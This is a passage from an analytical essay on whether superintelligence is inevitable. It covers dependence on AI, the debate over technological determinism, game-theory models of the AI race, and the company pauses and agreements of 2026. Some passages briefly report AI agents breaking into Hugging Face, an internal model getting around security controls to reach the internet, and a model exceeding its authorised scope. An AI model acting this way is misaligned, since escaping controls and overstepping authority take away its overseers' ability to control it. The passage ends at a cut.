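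Surveys of AI use are less useful for judging Jedlička's argument, because they don't separate resistance from indifference. A business that doesn't use AI may have staff or customers who object to it, or it may have no use for it. The surveys also don't directly test Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because gradual disempowerment is about how much institutions still need people. The share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from workers would be better measures of that.

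### From use to dependence to irreversibility

Wide use means that many people and organisations have adopted AI. Dependence means that they would lose a lot if they had to stop. Irreversibility means that they couldn't realistically stop, or couldn't realistically get back what they had lost. The Census survey and Narayanan's figures measure only use. A lack of profit from AI doesn't rule out dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor mention fields such as law where rivals all use AI against one another and the gains cancel out. A law firm in that position might see no rise in profit and still lose its clients if it stopped using AI.

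The direct way to measure dependence is to take AI away. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they went back to working without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 21 per cent lower. That is a worrying loss in a short time, but it concerns only one skill, and the result doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

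*The enrichment paradox* presents a mathematical model in which human skill collapses once AI's capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then takes longer to recover than institutions plan for. The threshold depends on the model's equations and the numbers put into them, so it isn't a measurement of any real society. Even if recovery were very slow, it would still be possible, because a country can train a new generation from books, records and the few people who kept up the skill.

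The most serious skills to lose are those needed to run institutions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which officials treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to judge its decisions, and so can no longer challenge them. Each step is plausible, but the last is the hardest to believe in full, since people can object to a result, such as a closed hospital, without understanding how it was decided.

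*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a stricter definition of permanent disempowerment, in which people must both lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence alone meets neither condition. Modern cities depend completely on electricity, yet people still decide who runs the power stations. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI is different because it can also replace the people who make the decisions.

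Lock-in can also be much weaker than this. A business might be free to choose among several AI suppliers before it signs, but unable to leave the one it picks. Narayanan has written about this kind of lock-in himself, as Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* records. Railways are an encouraging example of lock-in being undone. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and in 1886 the railways of the South moved thousands of miles of track to a new gauge in about two days. They could do it because they had agreed on a date and their workers still knew how to lay track.

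The slow adoption of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring could also make AI harder to remove, since organisations that take decades to build their work around it may also take decades to undo that. Their example of slow adoption is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. It is equally an example of lock-in, where an old system stays in place because replacing it is too difficult.

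*The enrichment paradox* suggests requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, which in its model preserves most of their ability. The exact figure is no more reliable than the threshold, but a hospital or ministry that tried it would learn how much worse its work gets without AI and how quickly its staff improve with practice, neither of which an adoption survey can measure.

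## Whether technology follows a fixed path

A rule that reserves some work for humans depends on a society's ability to decide how it uses a technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. If this view is right, laws and protests may change how soon AI spreads and who profits from it, but not what people eventually build.

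### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most forceful recent defence of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They gain if talented people believe them, which is a reason to check their examples but not to think they are wrong.

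They start from the fact that every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before people knew how to grind lenses. They call this web of dependencies a "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it.

The essay argues that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. By the essay's estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Isolated civilisations converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, tax officials and a professional army in a society that had developed separately from his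 own for more than 10,000 years. The essay infers from this that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They argue that bans only delay a technology. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed within five years. They conclude that nobody can hold back a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and that AI able to replace workers is such a technology. For example, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in.

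This argument is about automation, not the singularity. Barnett and Erdil themselves doubt that a software explosion would go very far, and a world where machines do all the work could still change slowly enough for people to follow. But if overwhelming advantages make automation inevitable, they should make superintelligence inevitable too, provided it is possible.

### What simultaneous invention proves

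*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) contains the classic evidence, a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. The two sociologists concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. They also thought nobody can know in advance what an invention will be.

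*Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010), adds later evidence. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46 per cent believed that someone had beaten them to a result once or twice, and another 16 per cent three times or more. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries each worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Wartime secrecy makes it unlikely that they copied one another.

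All this is good evidence that many inventions don't depend on one inventor. If Alexander Graham Bell had died young, people would still have telephones, since Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design on the same day as Bell's. But it doesn't follow that every possible technology gets built, because a list of inventions that people made twice leaves out the ones that nobody made.

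The statistics Kelly cites suggest that there could be many possible inventions that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled 1,546 cases of multiple invention and counted how many had two inventors, three, four and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people hit many targets at random. Kelly takes this as a sign that the inventions were bound to happen whoever made them. But the same distribution can also be used to estimate how many possible inventions nobody made.

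| Average number of independent inventors | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If each possible invention has one inventor on average, more than a third are never invented, even though simultaneous invention is common. The calculation is crude because it treats all inventions as equally easy to find.

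The same table shows how restraint could work. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* treats a discovery as inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have built up and enough investigators are focusing on the problem. Laws, funding and public disapproval all affect how many investigators do so. If a ban cut the average number of inventors in one period from 3 to 0.5, the share of inventions that nobody made would rise from 5 to 61 per cent. But over six periods under the same ban, the average would add up to 3 again. So in this model, a ban that some inventors get around mostly delays inventions, as Barnett and colleagues claim, and the length of the delay depends on how many get around it.

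Kelly's evidence on isolated societies has a similar gap. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. With the Americas as a fourth region, it was 0.85. But an innovation had to appear in three regions to be listed, so anything that only one region invented is missing. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since weaving cloth requires thread. And Kelly is wrong that metalwork always comes after pottery. People around the Great Lakes of North America hammered copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots.

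Kelly makes a more modest claim about the form that inventions take. At least 23 people invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly concludes that the electric light bulb was inevitable but that no particular bulb was. In an earlier version of the chapter, *Progression of the Inevitable*, he describes how two German physicists in Paris invented the transistor two months after Bell Labs did. Their employer saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory. American companies and agencies invested heavily in semiconductors, and the computer industry grew up in California rather than outside Paris. Kelly thinks such details often matter more to us than the inevitable part. He also admits that nobody could prove inevitability without rerunning history.

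### Inventions that came late

The essay also claims that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist, but the historical record supports this claim less well. A writer in the magazine Asterisk has charted more than 1,550 technologies and how they connect. The chart confirms that inventions grow out of earlier ones, but some appeared long after their prerequisites. An hourglass needs little more than sand and blown glass. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The chart's creator doesn't think it can predict the next big technology.

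Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, gives other examples. Drago co-founded another AI company, Workshop Labs, and wants developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions on which civilisations converge. Some historians say this was because the Aztecs had no animals to pull carts, but they could have pushed wheelbarrows. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

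A determinist could answer that Mexico City is now full of cars, but Drago rightly replies that a claim with no time limit can never be proved wrong. If superintelligence followed its prerequisites as slowly as the hourglass followed blown glass, it could be 1,300 years away. The gap will probably be shorter, because far more people work on AI than ever worked on sand timers. But then the date depends on how many people work on AI, and people can change that number.

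### Four technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues take the example of human cloning most seriously. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it. The United States has no federal law against it, but the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. The danger to the child is another deterrent, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. There is also little incentive to break the bans, because a clone would take twenty years to grow up and no country falls behind if its rivals clone people. These bans have therefore gone almost thirty years without being seriously tested. In 2018 a Chinese scientist broke a similar taboo by editing the genes of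 embryos that became twin girls, and a court sent him to prison.

The US regulator approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, but more than ninety reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, so the essay's claim that the country nearly ended nuclear power is an exaggeration. Stricter rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 were one cause of the halt in approvals. But costs had been rising before then, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and coal and gas were cheaper, so utilities had little reason to fight the rules. The US rules did not bind other countries, and France came to generate about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants. The incentive to use nuclear power has since grown. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart,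 to match the power that Microsoft's data centres use.

Biological weapons are a harder case because the incentive to cheat was stronger. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and since 1975 an international convention has banned countries from developing or keeping such weapons. More than 180 countries have joined, but the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and continued until about 1992. No country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since 1945. The weapons act slowly, can infect the attacker's own side, and add little for a country with nuclear weapons. This restraint on use did not extend to development, which may be the dangerous stage for superintelligence.

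Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has flown commercially since. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's rival design in 1971, and two years later US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Airlines could still fly such planes across oceans, but Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and only the British and French national airlines bought it. As with nuclear power, high costs explain much of the decline that people credit to restraint, and this restraint is ending too. A start-up's test plane broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

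### Whether the reply to these cases can be tested

Barnett and colleagues reply to the two cases they discuss by arguing that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. The same reasoning applies to supersonic airliners, since ordinary jets were a cheap substitute. It applies less well to biological weapons, because Soviet leaders thought them worth a huge secret programme.

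Drago objects that the reply is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call a technology's advantage decisive if people build it despite a ban and not decisive if they give it up. Drago is right to warn against using the argument this way, but it can be tested. Researchers could list the technologies that people thought feasible in 1965, have judges rate each one's expected advantage using documents from the time, and then count how many exist today.

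Such a test might go against the determinists. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and by the late 1960s airlines had reserved more than a hundred of Boeing's supersonic planes. Judges who read only those documents would probably rate both technologies highly. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the forecasts were wrong, but that would mean people can't reliably tell in advance which technologies offer an overwhelming advantage, and that doubt applies to AI as well. The evidence that AI is useful is already much better than it ever was for supersonic airliners, though a technology can be useful without giving anything close to an overwhelming advantage.

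The essay's preferred test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Nine countries have them, but many others could build them and haven't, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Their decisive military advantage ensured that somebody built them but didn't force every country to do so, partly because some countries had allies to protect them. A single builder might be enough to cause the singularity, so restraint by other countries might not prevent it.

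Drago thinks the essay's own energy example supports steering. Governments subsidised wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal, and both are now among the cheapest sources of electricity. (He says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but they make up nearly half of generating capacity and only about a third of output.) For AI, the counterpart would be systems that make workers more productive without replacing them, and he wants companies to build these while ordinary people still have money to spend on them. The example shows that people can create a substitute on purpose, but not that a good enough substitute exists for full automation. The cleaning robots are a reason to doubt that one does, since the work done by a tool that needs a person is limited by the number of people available to use it.

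He is less persuasive when he asks why anyone would need to recruit staff for an inevitable project. Someone can, without contradiction, believe that others will eventually build a technology and still want to build it sooner.

### Competition as the driving force

Critics mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe noted in a 2015 article in which he tries to rescue the useful part of the idea. Hard determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want. Dafoe proposes a weaker form in which people do choose, but economic and military competition determines which choices survive. For example, a state that turns down a better weapon may lose a war to a neighbour that adopted it, or may change its mind in time, and the weapon spreads in either case.

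He also argues that the answer depends on scale. Someone who studies one invention closely finds quarrels, accidents and changes of plan. Over centuries and across continents, these tend to cancel out and the pressure of competition becomes easier to see, so a historian of the light bulb and a determinist can both be right.

If competition drives the process, the pressure to adopt a technology depends on how much a country loses by refusing it. Suppose a country without the technology grows by 2 per cent a year and starts out the same size as its rival. If the technology raises the rival's growth to 2.2 per cent, the rival's economy is 4 per cent larger after twenty years, a gap the country could easily tolerate. At 5 per cent growth, the rival's economy is 79 per cent larger. At 32 per cent, it is about 170 times as large, and the country's independence may depend on the rival's goodwill.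 Barnett and colleagues expect something like the last case from AI. Whether they are right depends on bottlenecks in research and in the wider economy, rather than on the history of earlier inventions such as the telephone.

People can also change the penalty for refusing a technology. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay by a self-described technological determinist, cites the Amish, who have kept most modern technology out of their lives for generations. In a feudal age, a better-armed neighbour would have conquered them. They survive because their country's laws protect them from conquest, so a less competitive way of life can last as long as somebody restrains its competitors.

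Barnett and colleagues sound like hard determinists when they say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". But their reasons support only the weaker view, because the incentives they call unavoidable come from rivalry between companies and countries. Under hard determinism, the singularity is inevitable if it is possible, whereas competition makes it inevitable only if the competitors can't agree to hold back. The pauses at AI companies in 2026 have made whether they can agree a practical question.

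### Whether delay would still matter

Barnett and colleagues argue that bans only delay technology, and they compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. *Water Above the Ocean* answers that the route matters even if the end is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

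Both essays acknowledge that delay also has drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to speed up medical research, and *Water Above the Ocean* accepts that slowing down self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But if the same AI might also kill everyone, a year of preparation would save more lives on average than the delay lost if it cut that risk by more than 0.075 percentage points, because 0.075 per cent of eight billion people is 6 million. The one-in-ten figure is made up, and nobody knows how much a year of preparation would reduce the risk, which might not fall at all if people wasted the year.

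The delays in the historical cases were long. For more than twenty years, no airline has flown passengers faster than sound, and the ban on cloning people has lasted even longer. Even a ban with a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each year would last twenty years on average. That is most of the rest of a sixty-year-old's life, and long enough for governments to train inspectors and for researchers to find out whether they can control the systems they plan to build.

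Barnett and colleagues would still oppose the delay, because they think full automation will be good for people. They may be right, but that judgement needs its own evidence, and their essay offers only a few hopeful sentences about longer lives and greater joy. The inevitability of automation doesn't support it either, since people can have good reasons to delay something they can't prevent.

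## Whether competition makes restraint impossible

Vinge thought competition would prevent people from delaying the singularity. In 1993 he wrote that work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, so a country that forbids them only ensures that someone else gets them first. He called the singularity an inevitable consequence of people's natural competitiveness and of what technology makes possible.

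Vinge argues that even a sensible government may keep developing AI while wanting everyone to stop, because it fears its rivals more than the technology. He assumes that the advantage is worth the danger and that nobody can be sure the others have stopped.

### Smith's version

In November 2026 Noah Smith used Vinge's argument against the AI companies' calls for a slower pace. If AI sets off an intelligence explosion once it reaches some level of ability, he wrote in Noahpinion, slower progress only delays the explosion. Halving the pace might put it in 2037 instead of 2032, or in 2030 instead of 2028. Smith is a little more optimistic than Vinge, since he thinks frightened countries could slow AI down. But he thinks only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve a halt.

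He is right about a rule that slows all AI progress equally, but a rule aimed at the feedback loop could do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

Suppose each generation of models doubles the efficiency of AI software and then does the research for the next generation. With r = 2, the doublings soon take less than a month, and in theory infinitely many fit into two years. A 90-day wait per generation allows only about four generations a year, or a 16-fold improvement. That is still very fast but only exponential, and people would have three months to study each model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which allows 26 generations a year and a 67-million-fold improvement, so it would hardly slow an explosion.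 Companies could also weaken either rule by making each generation a bigger jump or by letting older models continue the research.

So Smith is too quick to say that only a complete halt would work. But a waiting period helps only if everyone who could start an intelligence explosion follows it, and Vinge would expect somebody to break it.

### A game with two players

Two companies or two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or to pace themselves, which means holding back until their safety work has caught up. Each gets 3 if both pace themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each cell shows A's result and then B's.

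| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what Vinge had in mind.

Now suppose that racing endangers everybody, so that both players lose 2 whenever anyone races.

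| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B paces, A now does better by pacing too (3 against 2), but if B races, A still does better by racing (0 against −1). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither player gains by being the only one to abandon mutual pacing or mutual racing, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p − 1 on average and racing 2p, so A should pace only if p is above one half.

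If the shared danger lowers A's payoff by d instead of 2, A should pace when p, the chance that B will pace, is above 1/d. With a loss of 4, p must be above 25 per cent, and with a loss of 10, above 10 per cent. If the loss is 1 or less, A should race whatever it expects B to do.

But a player who is certain that the other is racing should race, however large the danger, because the danger exists anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more detailed model. Economists normally expect companies to delay an investment that could go badly wrong, and to delay longer when the potential harm is greater. When the winner gets a large advantage, though, the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive. In the paper's model, competitors end up racing as if the catastrophe weren't possible.

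In the two-player game, this result holds only if a second racer adds no danger. Suppose one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 2 and two racers lower it by 5. If the other player races, A gets −1 by pacing and −3 by racing, so A should pace. A second racer plausibly does add danger in AI, because each careless company is another possible source of an accident.

Several authors deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that speed comes at the expense of safety, that the gains from winning may be smaller than people think, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if that is true, a race could provoke a war between great powers, and the winner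 might lose control of the system or use it to undermine democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

These are good reasons to think that the second table is closer to the truth than the first. But players act on the payoffs they believe in. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November President Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, which is short for "super intelligence". A leader who thinks that winning matters above all else and that the danger is small will act as if the first table were correct, even if the second is more accurate.

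### How careful the winner can afford to be

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the best-known formal model of the race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Each competitor has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which sets its chance of avoiding a disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

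Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and each cares only about winning. The rival can drop all its precautions and score 0.5. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety level just below 0.3, which means a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader were only 0.1 ahead, the risk would be 90 per cent.

The risk is lower if the competitors mind losing less. Suppose each values the other's safe victory half as much as its own. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.6, because the rival would have to drop to 0.3 to overtake it, and a 30 per cent chance of its own safe victory is worth no more to the rival than a 60 per cent chance of the leader's. The risk of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

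Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can rise when competitors know more about one another's capabilities. Inspectors therefore need to show how careful each company is being, because revealing only how close the race is could make it more dangerous.

Even a company that cares only about profit can gain by waiting. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the prize is worth the yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly chance that the profits end. If both are 5 per cent, a profit of 1 a year is worth 10. If waiting cut the chance of the profits ending to 3 per cent, the same profit would be worth 12.5. The company could then give up almost a fifth of its yearly profit to rivals and still gain, leaving aside income lost during the wait.

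### How belief in inevitability feeds the race

Vinge didn't mention competition in his 1983 article but added it to his argument ten years later. Fisher and Severini think it deserves its own name, a "competition explosion", alongside the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers distinguishes.

The assurance game shows how belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling, as Fisher and Severini warn. If the danger cost is 2 and each player thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will pace, both pace. If a persuasive essay then convinces them that nobody can stop superintelligence, and each lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, both race. Each sees the other racing and concludes that the essay was right, although the technology and the payoffs have not changed.

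There is some anecdotal evidence of this among people who build AI. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who describes a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among them. Some want an outside force to stop them, she says, because they feel they can't stop on their own. That wish is reasonable in either game, since each player gets a payoff of 3 if a rule binds them both. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that taking advanced AI seriously has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades. If he is right, people have a reason to hold the belief whether or not it is true.

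Belief that superintelligence is dangerous, by contrast, makes restraint easier, because pacing then requires less trust. Someone who warns that it is both close and dangerous therefore encourages both restraint and racing.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

Anthropic's record in the first half of 2026 fits Vinge's argument. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped the promise, and Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June it was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, dismisses that offer as one Anthropic would never have to honour. This is a little unfair, because a sensible player in an assurance game offers to slow down if the others do. Such an offer can work if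 enough players make it and can check on one another.

Then companies began to hold back without waiting for their rivals. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Racing drivers obey the flag partly because officials watch every car and penalise anyone who overtakes, and no one was policing AI companies in this way.

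| Step | Who took it | Binding? | Outside check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | One company | No | None known | Anthropic released new models in September and November |
| OpenAI shelves a model release (September) | One company | No | Anyone can see that the model isn't on sale | Google released four models by 18 November |
| Evaluators work inside companies (from September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No | The evaluators, with limited access | OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge |
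| White House accord (September) | Six US companies | No | Promises outside auditors | Chinese companies aren't part of it |
| US and China agree on military AI (November) | Two governments | No written text | None | The US tightened chip limits the same week |
| Anthropic delays training (November) | One company | No | None | Too early to tell |

The slogan in autumn 2026 was "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of a non-binding open letter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan in September. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the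 first step.

Amodei changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development and because the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he says, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Smith replies that safety research would fall behind at once in an intelligence explosion, however much time people had gained. That may be true, but researchers could do much of the useful work before the explosion started.

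Amodei doesn't use "pacing" to mean stopping, and his November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether competition is his real reason for carrying on. If he would support such a pause, he objects only to the lack of an agreement, as a player in an assurance game would.

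### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's restraint mostly followed accidents. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. These decisions show that competition didn't force OpenAI to go ahead regardless. They don't show that it would give up an advantage for the sake of safety, because a company has selfish reasons not to sell a model like Astra.

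In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They also write that the company has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply, which is the problem a player faces in the assurance game.

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead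 over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies.

The pause is only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic is giving up more than it would by only changing a date, because it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. It also says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

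Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day that training starts. Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real. But the company still decides for itself when it has done enough. It also released new models on 9 November, although it is now withholding some newer ones from general release until it can detect misuse better.

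Other companies carried on in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's essay, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google had probably started work on those models long before its rivals paused, so the releases don't show that it sped up to exploit the pauses. But Vinge's argument doesn't require that, because a company that holds back loses ground even if its rivals only continue as before. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding its Mythos model back from February to June.

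Competition can also spread good habits, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to match the pledge on evaluators fits this account, although it had also just had a serious accident and needed to restore trust. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The method seems likely to spread precautions that take little time or money more easily than long delays, because recruits can choose an employer for its safety practices but may leave one that falls far behind.

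### Laws and agreements

A law could change the payoffs within a country. In the first table, a penalty of more than 1 for each player who races would make pacing the better choice whatever the other does. Racing alone would then bring less than the 3 from pacing together, and racing together would bring less than the 1 from pacing alone. Vinge's argument is therefore much weaker for companies under one government than for countries, which have no government above them to impose the penalty.

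*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, September 2026) describes OpenAI as wanting somebody to step in. For now, the law may make coordination harder. According to the Chinese edition of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a joint slowdown by competitors could count as collusion, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support.

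In his November essay, he asks Congress for risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement and a way to control the pace of the most capable models. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published an essay calling for a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. UA.News points out that they don't say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. OpenAI would track capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist accepts that laboratories calculate this differently, so companies would be hard to compare.

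Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that a slowdown would suit the AI companies, because each more capable model costs far more than the last. If so, pacing together may be worth more to them than assumed in the table, and an agreement would be easier to keep. Jensen Huang disagreed with the calls for a slowdown, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies need to compete. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators, and that rules written around the biggest companies would keep newcomers out. These are serious objections to the proposed law, but they don't show that it would fail to slow the race, and a cartel of a few large companies might even find it easier to hold back.

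The White House accord of 29 September is the closest thing the American companies have to a joint agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". It therefore imposes no penalty, although the companies could learn something about one another from the auditors' reports.

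Agreements between countries have been more limited. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November. The two countries also set up a hotline for AI incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

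Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement would govern only how AI is used in war, not how capable it becomes. Bessent said the agreement wouldn't affect the competition and that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump spoke of joint guardrails and moderate regulation, but he also rejected any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. Vinge would have expected governments to accept rules like these, since neither side falls behind by following them. A hotline could still build some of the trust that pacing requires.

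### What inspectors could check

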